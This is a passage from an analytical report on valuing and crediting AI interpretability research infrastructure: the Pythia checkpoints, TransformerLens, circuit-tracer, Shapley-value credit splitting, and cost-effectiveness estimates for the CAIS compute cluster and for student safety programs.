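The last column assumes that the four GPUs run without a break at EleutherAI's speed. Khandelwal and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter model on four GPUs in 18 days, compared with 50 under that assumption, so newer equipment and methods could shorten all of these times considerably. A determined group could therefore have done the smallest study without Pythia. Few would have spent most of a year preparing for the largest, although Tigges worked at EleutherAI, which had more experience training such models than almost any university group.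 Groups that trained their own models would also have found it harder to compare results with one another.

#### What could replace Pythia now

The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released the first OLMo model in February 2024 (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, *OLMo*, 2024). Later versions have become serious substitutes for Pythia. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo-2 as its main model and Pythia only as a check. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) combines Pythia with OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and two models from another open project, LLM360, and leaves out the smallest Pythia models because they performed poorly. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) also compares Pythia with models from the OLMo family. If Pythia disappeared today, researchers would lose a useful comparison but could still study most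 questions about training.

The earliest training steps are an exception. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses Pythia checkpoints from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, but its earliest OLMo-2 checkpoint is from step 1,000. It also has early checkpoints for GPT-2 small, though these cover only one model size.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows how much early checkpoints can matter. In one analysis of a Pythia model, 24.1% of the features peaked early and then faded. That share fell to 0.02% when the analysis was repeated without the checkpoints before step 256. The model was the same both times, so the pattern may partly reflect the method of analysis. Either way, researchers could not have found it from the later checkpoints alone.

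The first version of Pythia didn't include these early checkpoints. EleutherAI added them when it retrained the whole suite in early 2023, mainly to make the training settings more consistent. The retraining used about half of the project's 544,280 GPU hours. Stability AI supplied the computing for training, and CoreWeave supplied some for testing. Dutch and British public grants supported two of the authors. Public funders can therefore claim some credit for Pythia, but they didn't pay for the computing that produced its checkpoints.

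### TransformerLens and Garcon

TransformerLens grew out of an internal tool at Anthropic called Garcon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's interpretability team used the tool to read and change the values inside a model as it runs. Anthropic built it because its largest models didn't fit on one machine. The tool had only about 1,000 lines of code but relied heavily on other systems Anthropic had already built.

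Neel Nanda then left Anthropic to do independent research. He explains in the TransformerLens README that he wrote the library because he was "extremely frustrated" with the free tools available, and he credits Garcon's interface as the inspiration for the library's core features. Many outsiders therefore use a free tool whose design came partly from Anthropic, which had published a description of Garcon.

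Researchers could already do this kind of work on small models. Elhage and colleagues mention that people often used ordinary notebooks and "hooks", a feature of the PyTorch library that gives access to a computation's intermediate values. TransformerLens made the work quicker and more uniform. According to the library's documentation, it runs many GPT-style models through one shared implementation, so a researcher can often move an analysis to another model by changing a name. However, the shared code is harder to read.

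It is difficult to say how much this increased research, because the library arrived together with a lot of teaching. A tutorial by StefanHex, from the winter 2022 cohort of a training program for AI safety researchers, offered to get readers started on practical interpretability in one weekend using TransformerLens. Nanda also wrote guides and a list of 200 open problems. Someone who read the tutorial, picked a problem from the list and used the library drew on at least three resources. The library made the teaching faster but might have attracted few newcomers without it.

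The README's list of research is also weaker evidence of the library's effect than it looks, because Nanda is an author of five of the eight main entries. He would have needed some tool for those papers anyway, and had shown that he could write one. The other three entries and Connor Kissane's partial replication of an Anthropic result are better evidence of what the library did for other people.

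#### Did it keep researchers on small models?

One could argue that TransformerLens held the field back by making small models so convenient. In his note, Nanda encourages newcomers to work on small models in a free online notebook. The library's interface is copied from Garcon, but it lacks the Anthropic systems that spread a large model across many machines. TransformerLens made small-model research easier and left large-model research about as difficult as before, so some people probably chose small models.

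But "kept" implies that these researchers would otherwise have studied larger models, though many had no machine that could run one. Researchers also commonly studied small models in notebooks before the library existed. The NDIF team's survey of which models researchers study couldn't separate the effect of software from the effect of equipment.

Newer versions of TransformerLens offer a partial test of whether software kept researchers on smaller models. The library now loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 families, so its list of supported models constrains researchers much less. If software was the main obstacle, groups with powerful GPUs should have moved to larger models once the list grew. If they didn't, habit or the choice of research question is a better explanation. The longer list changes little for groups without such GPUs.

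### circuit-tracer

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. It breaks the computation into features using transcoders, which are simpler components trained to imitate parts of the model. The features form a graph that runs from the words of the question to the answer. Two months later, a free library called circuit-tracer made the method available for open models.

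Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated *circuit-tracer* on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph for Google's small Gemma-2 model included features for Texas. When they suppressed those features and strengthened features for California, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Anthropic had already reported a Texas step in its own model, so they reproduced that finding without needing access to Anthropic's model.

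Many organisations contributed to this result. The information below comes from Hanna and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), except for the fact that NSF funds NDIF.

| Part | Who made it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing method | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| circuit-tracer library | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | Anthropic's Fellows Program |
| Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | Google, Meta and Alibaba | The same companies |
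| First transcoders for Gemma | Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project | Google DeepMind |
| Default access to models' internal values | TransformerLens | Largely its contributors, in time |
| Website for making and sharing graphs | Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia | Neither source names a funder |
| Remote computing, planned in 2025 | NDIF | NSF |

Most of these parts had a substitute. EleutherAI independently released Attribute, a library for the same method, and the company Goodfire wrote one for internal use. NNsight could replace TransformerLens, though Hanna and colleagues found it slower. They also trained their own transcoders for all three model families, so without Gemma Scope they could probably have started with those, at more cost and perhaps some months later. Users with a suitable GPU could make graphs without Neuronpedia.

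Anthropic's method is harder to replace. An older library could find a similar kind of circuit, but only in models of up to 2 billion parameters, and users had to assemble a dataset first. The circuit-tracer library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters and needed only a single question. The work also depended on having open models, but not on any particular one.

The public contribution was small at this stage. The NNsight team helped connect its software to circuit-tracer, but the connection to the NDIF servers was still only planned when Hanna and colleagues published. If it was completed later, it would matter most for models too large for a user's own GPU. Most of the early work used small models, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 runs even on a free online GPU. In a joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the new implementations reproduced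 many of Anthropic's findings, but that their results in small models were often less "exciting". Visitors to Neuronpedia had made over 7,000 graphs by then, though one person could have made dozens of them.

The same people also appear in all three histories. Nanda worked on Garcon, TransformerLens and Gemma Scope. Hanna helped trace circuits through Pythia's checkpoints before he wrote circuit-tracer, and Curt Tigges, who led the Pythia study, became science lead at Decode Research. Each project drew on their experience, which a list of tools and models leaves out.

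### Why the credit doesn't add up

When a piece of research needs several resources, each one can truthfully claim a large share of it. Suppose that a model suite on its own would lead to 2 results and a software tool on its own to 4. Together they lead to 10, because the tool makes the suite much easier to study. Without either, there would be none. (The numbers are invented.)

One way to assign credit is to ask how many results would disappear without each resource:

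suite: 10 − 4 = 6

tool: 10 − 2 = 8.

Both answers are correct, but they add up to 14 and there are only 10 results. Crediting each resource with what it would achieve alone gives 2 + 4 = 6, which leaves 4 results uncredited.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing the total among the resources. Each resource's share is the amount it adds when the resources are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

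| Order of arrival | Suite adds | Tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Suite, then tool | 2 | 8 |
| Tool, then suite | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The suite gets 4 and the tool 6, for a total of 10. For any number of resources, the credit for resource i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)],

where v is the number of results that a given set of resources would produce.

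Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, resources that contribute identically must get the same share, a resource that never adds anything must get nothing, and a resource's share for two separate bodies of research combined must equal the sum of its shares for each. If several funders want to avoid claiming the same paper twice, and they accept these conditions and agree on the numbers, the Shapley value determines how to divide the credit.

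Four of the ten results need both resources, and the Shapley value gives each resource half the credit for them because it treats every order of arrival as equally likely. That split doesn't establish who was responsible. A funder could reasonably prefer to use the actual order, which would credit all four to the resource that came second. TransformerLens came out before Pythia, and if the tool in the example also came first, it would get 4 and the suite 6, the reverse of their Shapley shares.

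The division also depends on which inputs are on the list. Suppose that every result also needed a grant to pay the researcher. With the grant included, there are six orders of arrival, and the averages are:

- suite: 14/6 ≈ 2.3
- tool: 20/6 ≈ 3.3
- grant: 26/6 ≈ 4.3.

The suite's share has fallen from 4 to 2.3, although neither the suite nor the research has changed. Someone who thinks the grant would have existed anyway can treat it as background, which restores the old figures, and the formula provides no basis for choosing between the two treatments.

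Substitutes cause the opposite problem. If either circuit-tracer or Attribute would have been enough for 10 results, removing one library would lose none of them, so "lost without it" gives both zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each 5. Crediting each with 5 may be a fair way to thank the developers, but zero is the relevant figure for a funder deciding whether to keep paying for one library while the other is available.

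Similarly, a funder thinking of closing the suite in the first example should expect to lose 6 results if the tool remains and all 10 if both close. The Shapley value of 4 doesn't predict either loss.

The calculation also needs an estimate of the outcome for every combination of resources. The seven parts in the circuit-tracer table have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including the one with none of them, and only a few have occurred. An evaluator would have to guess the outcomes of the rest, and readers couldn't tell from the final shares how much was guessed.

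### Company releases, other grants and delays

Companies' free releases, rather than public or philanthropic infrastructure, may explain much of the growth in open interpretability research. Llama, Gemma and Qwen gave outsiders better models to study, and Gemma Scope saved them from training their own transcoders. If the number of papers using NDIF increases after a company releases a popular model, some of the increase is due to the release. NDIF may still have been necessary for people who couldn't run the model themselves, but an evaluator can't credit hosting with everything done on a hosted model.

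Companies can also stop releasing models, so a public funder may want to know what its infrastructure would achieve without those models. An estimate made while companies are still releasing them doesn't measure this.

Many researchers hold several grants, and money can move between purposes. A lab might set aside $60,000 to rent GPUs and then get free time on a public cluster. It runs the planned experiments on the cluster and spends the $60,000 on a research assistant. The resulting paper appears on the cluster's list of publications, although the experiments would have happened anyway. The cluster's actual contribution is the assistant's work, which may not use the cluster at all. Tracing the paper back to its inputs would not reveal this, so an evaluator would have to ask the lab how its budget changed.

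Long delays also make credit harder to assign. *Learning to Read Out* appeared in October 2026, three and a half years after EleutherAI saved the checkpoints the paper needed. A review of Pythia after two years would have missed it. A later review finds more results, but by then others have had time to build alternatives, so it is harder to say what would have happened without the resource. If EleutherAI had never saved those checkpoints, another group might have saved similar ones by 2026.

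Effects on questions that nobody pursued are the hardest to trace. Biderman and colleagues trained the Pythia models on English text, partly because they couldn't vouch for the quality of the multilingual datasets. They also trained each model only once for each version of the data. They estimated that repeating the training from 25 random starting points would have cost about $10 million. Researchers who used Pythia could easily study how an English model develops, but not whether a different starting point would have changed that development.

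*PolyPythias* (2025) partly filled that gap by adding 45 training runs, for a total of ten random starting points at each of five model sizes. It found that training was largely stable. For two years, though, Pythia probably drew attention towards questions researchers could use it to answer and away from others. A researcher who gave up on a multilingual study in 2023 left no paper, and would have had to give up without Pythia too, unless another suite had been built instead.

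### What a tool saves when software can write software

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. By 2026 they can produce much of the supporting code that interpretability research needs, which changes Y(0) for software. A researcher without TransformerLens in 2022 might have spent weeks writing code to read a model's internal values. Today an agent could draft it much faster. Writing Garcon's roughly 1,000 lines would no longer be a large job, although building the Anthropic systems underneath them still might be.

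To see how this affects credit in the earlier example, suppose a coding agent can do most of what the tool does, so the suite alone leads to 8 results instead of 2. The other figures stay the same.

| | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Results from the suite alone | 2 | 8 |
| Results from the tool alone | 4 | 4 |
| Results from both | 10 | 10 |
| Lost without the tool | 8 | 2 |
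| Tool's Shapley value | 6 | 3 |
| Suite's Shapley value | 4 | 7 |

The tool works as well as before, but a funder would now lose much less by closing it. An evaluation based on research from 2023 could therefore overstate the library's value to a new project in 2026, though it would still be accurate for the earlier research, whose authors didn't have these agents.

Unlike quickly written code, a shared library has been tested by many people and makes results from different groups easier to compare. In TransformerLens, for example, the older interface adjusts a model's weights by default before analysis and the newer one leaves them as published, so the same model can give different internal values. The README documents this difference and a setting that restores the old behaviour. If fifty researchers each asked an agent to write their own version of the library, some would probably make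 different choices without noticing.

Agents can also make a library more useful. Open Skill Index's *TransformerLens* gives Anthropic's Claude Code instructions for using the library of that name, so a researcher can ask for an experiment without learning the commands. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether agents could also propose explanations of a model's behaviour and design experiments to test them. If they can, demand for well-tested tools could rise even as each tool becomes easier to replace. METR's trials of coding tools don't show conclusively how much time researchers would save.

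Computing power and saved models are harder to replace in this way. An agent can write the code to train a suite like Pythia, but it can't recover early checkpoints that nobody saved, and somebody still has to supply the GPUs.

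## Estimates of value for money

Funders usually have to choose between a computing cluster, a software grant and another researcher's salary, so they need a common unit to compare them, and most estimates use money. Some evaluators calculate the replacement cost, which is what users would have paid for the same service elsewhere. Others try to value what the users produced. Replacement cost is much easier to calculate, but it values the computing, not the research.

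### What the service would cost elsewhere

Nobody sells time on most academic supercomputers, so there is no income from which to calculate an ordinary return on investment (ROI). Snapp-Childs and colleagues describe a substitute:

ROI proxy = market value of services and products ÷ total cost of providing them.

One way to estimate value for money is to divide the market value of the computing time used by what it cost the funder. The market value is the number of hours used multiplied by the hourly price of a similar machine from a cloud company. For a university's own machine, the cost covers purchase, maintenance, administrators' pay, electricity and space. A ratio above 1 means that the funder would have paid more on the open market.

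In the studies that Snapp-Childs and colleagues cite, one university would have paid about three times as much to rent its computing commercially, and NSF would have paid two to three times as much for the services it bought from XSEDE, the predecessor of ACCESS. The costs and hours in such studies come from records, and the prices are real, but the evaluator chooses which prices to apply. Cloud companies charge much less for spare capacity that they can take back at short notice than for reserved machines. Snapp-Childs and colleagues prefer the reserved price because most researchers expect a cluster to let their jobs finish. That is reasonable, but it raises the ratio of commercial to actual cost, and four of the five authors declare NSF awards for facilities of this kind.

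A ratio of 3 is good evidence that the operator provided computing cheaply. It says nothing about whether the jobs were worth running.

### The CAIS cluster as an illustration

The CAIS cluster has 256 GPUs. If they are in use 70% of the time and renting one costs $1.50 an hour, the replacement cost is

256 × 8,760 × 0.70 × $1.50 ≈ $2.4 million a year.

Only the number of GPUs comes from CAIS. The other two inputs are assumptions, and CAIS doesn't appear to have published a figure for either. Here is how the estimate changes under other assumptions, in millions of dollars a year.

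| Price per GPU hour | 40% in use | 70% in use | 90% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| $1.50 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| $3.00 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

The highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest. CAIS could remove most of this uncertainty in an afternoon by multiplying the hours its scheduler records by the prices cloud companies publish. The prices should be from the year of use, because a processor usually gets cheaper to rent as newer ones come out.

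The market price used for comparison should also be for the hardware a group needs. The Center for AI Safety says its cluster has A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory and very fast connections between machines. A group that spreads one model across many GPUs needs those connections and would have to pay for them elsewhere. A group that runs small experiments on one GPU could rent something cheaper, so a single price for the whole cluster would be wrong for some users.

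*Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*, by WEKA, which supplies the cluster's storage software, reports that use of storage space on the GPU machines rose from 20% to 100%. It lists this figure under GPU utilisation, but the figure doesn't measure the share of time the GPUs were in use. WEKA also reports that the GPUs used to sit idle while they waited for data from the old storage system. Replacement cost counts those idle hours in full if a job had reserved the GPUs, although a better machine might have finished the same job in less time.

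The amount CAIS spent is easier to find. According to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which reproduces the charity's tax filing, the cluster program cost $2.8 million in 2023. The cluster opened in February of that year, so eleven months of use at the assumed rates would be worth about $2.2 million, and

ROI proxy = 2.2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.8.

The program would have broken even at $1.95 an hour, so an error of 45 cents in the assumed price is enough to reverse the conclusion. The $2.8 million probably also paid for support staff, which a GPU rental alone doesn't include.

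A ratio close to 1 shouldn't be surprising here because, according to WEKA, the cluster runs in Oracle's commercial cloud. CAIS rents GPUs in bulk and gives the time away, so its costs are already largely market prices. The calculation mostly compares what one large customer pays with what many small ones would have paid. A funder could use it to detect a bulk discount, but not to judge whether giving researchers the GPUs was a good idea.

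### Why users' value differs from the market price

Replacement cost can overstate the value of free computing, because people use more of something when it is free. In an invented example, a group uses 10,000 GPU hours on a free cluster and would have bought 2,000 of them at $1.50 an hour. At replacement cost, all 10,000 hours are worth $15,000. The 2,000 hours it would have bought saved the group $3,000. It valued each of the other 8,000 at less than $1.50, or it would have bought them too. If their value to the group fell steadily from $1.50 to nothing, they averaged 75 cents and were worth $6,000. The total value is then $9,000, which replacement cost overstates by two-thirds.

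The value of a GPU hour on the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cluster could easily vary over the year. Approved projects have no cap on GPU hours, so a group has little reason not to run a marginal experiment when the machines are free. In the weeks before a conference deadline, when CAIS expects high demand and users may be unable to reserve GPUs, an hour can be worth far more to its user than the annual average.

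For other users, the market price understates the value of computing time. A professor with no budget for cloud computing would have bought none at any price, however good her project was. A group's willingness to pay also leaves out the benefit to everyone else, which is the main reason to fund safety research. If a funder would have paid $50,000 for the results of a study that needed 10,000 GPU hours, valuing those hours at their market price of $15,000 omits most of the study's value to the funder.

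To separate the two kinds of hour, an evaluator has to ask users about their budgets and alternatives.

### What the outputs are worth

Valuing outputs avoids this problem but brings back the problem of shared credit. For example, Snapp-Childs and colleagues say that NSF "leveraged" $200 million of spending on XSEDE to support $4.5 billion of research grants, but they warn against treating the whole $4.5 billion as a return on XSEDE.

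For XSEDE, some of the same researchers instead listed end products of research that had used the system, found published market values for as many as they could, and calculated what share of that value XSEDE would need credit for to cover its cost. They judged that it deserved at least 1%, which was enough, so the listed products must have been worth at least 100 times what XSEDE cost.

XSEDE could deserve 1% of the credit and still have added almost nothing, if the researchers would have found other machines without it. The argument is appealing because few people would object to 1%.

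The same break-even calculation works better with additionality in place of credit. The tax filing that Impala reproduces counts 36 papers from the CAIS cluster in 2023, including some still under review, or about $78,000 per paper. Suppose that a funder values an additional safety paper at V dollars. The cluster breaks even if the share of its papers that would not otherwise have existed is at least

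2,800,000 / (36 × V).

If a paper is worth $250,000, at least 31% of the papers must have depended on the cluster to justify its cost. If a paper is worth $100,000, the threshold is 78%. A funder who values a paper at less than $78,000 would need some other benefit to justify the cost, even if every paper depended on the cluster. In CAIS's user survey, 70% of respondents said their project would be impossible in its current scope without the cluster. If that share also applied to papers, and none of those papers would have been written without the cluster, it would be well above the 31% threshold but slightly below the 78% threshold. The true thresholds are somewhat lower, because some of the computing done in 2023 led to papers that appeared later.

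Evaluators sometimes use regional economic multipliers instead, which estimate the jobs and business activity that spending creates. Snapp-Childs and colleagues call the result an "unimpeachable lower bound" on a facility's regional economic impact. But it is a poor measure of research infrastructure, because evaluators could use the same models to produce a figure for a parking garage, and the estimates for a computing cluster would include jobs and sales even if it had no effect on anyone's research.

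### Universities' computing and their research income

Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, start from whole universities. Economists use production functions to relate a factory's output to the labour and capital it employs. Smith and colleagues treated a university's computers as the capital and its computing staff as the labour. With 86 yearly observations from five large American research universities, they fitted the equation

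research spending = 155 + 0.030 × teraflops + 145 × staff pay,

where the money is in millions of dollars a year and teraflops measure the computers' speed. An extra 100 teraflops goes with about $3 million more research spending, and an extra $100,000 of staff pay with $14.5 million more. One of the universities reported 10,900 teraflops and $2.65 million of pay, for which the equation gives about $865 million. It actually spent a little over $845 million on research in 2023.

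Both inputs come from the universities' own records, and the outputs come from public data. A separate survey of 28 universities in spring 2025 relied more on assumptions. Where a university gave only a number of staff, Smith and colleagues multiplied it by $90,000. To estimate total computing budgets, they assumed that pay makes up 34% of the total, a figure for businesses' IT departments.

The equation fits well, but these are correlations, and it would be a mistake to expect $14.5 million from hiring one more person. In the survey, computing pay averaged 0.29% of research spending. Imagine a university that always set its computing payroll at exactly that share. Every $100,000 of pay would go with

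$100,000 / 0.0029 ≈ $34.5 million

of research spending, even if the staff did nothing all day. Smith and colleagues also offer the 0.29% as a guide to how much a university should spend. Any university that follows this advice will strengthen the correlation whether or not its computers help. Time has a similar effect, since computing capacity at the five universities grew by 41% a year and would correlate with nearly anything else that was growing.

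Institution A fits the pattern worst of the five universities, but it may be the most informative. Its spending on computing staff rose until 2017, when its president, provost and chief information officer retired, then fell until a new information officer reversed the cuts after 2021. These changes had little obvious connection with the growth of research. An extra $100,000 of pay was associated with only $0.3 million of extra research spending, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A budget that changes independently of research is useful to an evaluator, although Smith and colleagues think the volatility explains the weak association and makes pay useless as a predictor there. The result is only weak evidence that the link isn't causal, because there are just 15 observations and the change of leadership may have affected much else. Still, the high correlations at the other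 universities do little to outweigh it.

These figures also tend to grow as people repeat them. Snapp-Childs and colleagues write that $100,000 of computers, or about 200 teraflops, would correspond with $6.45 million of extra research spending at Purdue University. Their own table gives $1.29 million per 100 teraflops, so 200 teraflops would correspond with about $2.6 million, and $6.45 million would take 500 teraflops. Smith and colleagues report the same Purdue work as $2.59 million per 100 teraflops, so even the correlation is uncertain by a factor of two.

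### Research years as the unit

Research income is a poor measure of AI safety. In 2023, CAIS commissioned models that value programs in adjusted years of research instead. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines a quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making models withstand hostile inputs. For each participant in a program, the model calculates

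QARYs = ∫₀⁶⁰ (hours × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

which adds up a 60-year career. It makes the calculation twice, with and without the program, and the difference is the benefit. In a simple example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and working for 58 years. Without the program they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety. The benefit is

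10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs,

or 58 per million dollars.

The full model counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. It values research a year from now 20% less than research today, on the grounds that new fields grow fast and early work has more influence. This table shows the estimates for four programs as the model adds its adjustments. All figures except the cost are in QARYs per million dollars.

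| Program | Cost | Cost and numbers only | With careers and roles | With ability and relevance | With productivity, leaving AI and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a ten-day program for high school students | $9 million | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
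| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The last column is the result. For comparison, paying a talented scientist for a year scored 170, and paying a talented PhD student for five years scored 35.

Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold disagreement about any of them changes the benefit tenfold. In the analysis, two plausible views of which research is relevant could lead to results that differ by a factor of 1,000. The time discount also had a large effect on the totals but seldom changed the ranking. Moderate changes to labour costs, fixed costs and job prospects each altered results by a factor of about three at most.

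The time discount would matter a great deal for a model suite such as Pythia. At 20% a year, a funder deciding in 2023 would have given *Learning to Read Out*, which appeared three and a half years later, 46% of its full value (0.8^3.5).

#### Applying the method to a cluster

None of these programs provides computing or tools, and no funder appears to have published a later retrospective that values either in this way. A rough attempt shows what one would need. Take the 200 researchers and the $2.8 million from CAIS's first year, and invent the rest: 20 of the users are professors, 180 are PhD students, and the cluster lets each do 10% more research in a year. On the model's weights they amount to

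20 × 10 + 180 × 0.1 = 218 scientists.

At average ability and relevance, the cluster adds 21.8 QARYs, or about 8 per million dollars. If its users' research is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the estimate rises to 78 per million. If a professor counts as one scientist instead of ten, it drops from 8 to 1.4. The 10% effect, which evaluators work hardest to measure, influences the estimate less than either the relevance weight or the professor weight, unless it is wrong by more than a factor of about five.

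### Whether the numbers only restate their assumptions

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes most of its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", adjusted afterwards to make them consistent. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the figures for their own program. For example, the model assumes that a talented scientist has ten times average ability and does work of ten times the usual relevance, so one year of work becomes 100 QARYs, which small discounts reduce to 84. Nobody observed either factor of ten. One reader asked which of the main inputs came from evidence gathered by the programs and which from CAIS's own views, and readers should ask the same of any such estimate.

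The usual reply is that an explicit model shows which unknown matters most. People who choose between grants by instinct also make assumptions about relevance and timing, but nobody can check them. The reply is largely right here, because if two funders differ a hundredfold on how much interpretability helps safety, auditing a cluster's electricity bill won't resolve the disagreement. Publishing the code also helped, since another reader searched it for the tenfold figure for ability and found that the parameter files set ability to one.

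Evaluators may not be able to reduce the most important uncertainty, which is how much a paper on interpretability is worth compared with one on robustness. A survey or lottery can measure how many papers a cluster made possible, but not how much those papers are worth. If two compute programs serve similar researchers on similar topics, relevance multiplies both results equally and cancels out of the ratio between them, so a funder can compare the programs on cost and additionality alone. Relevance doesn't cancel out when the funder is choosing between a cluster and a summer course, or between NDIF and a grant for policy research.
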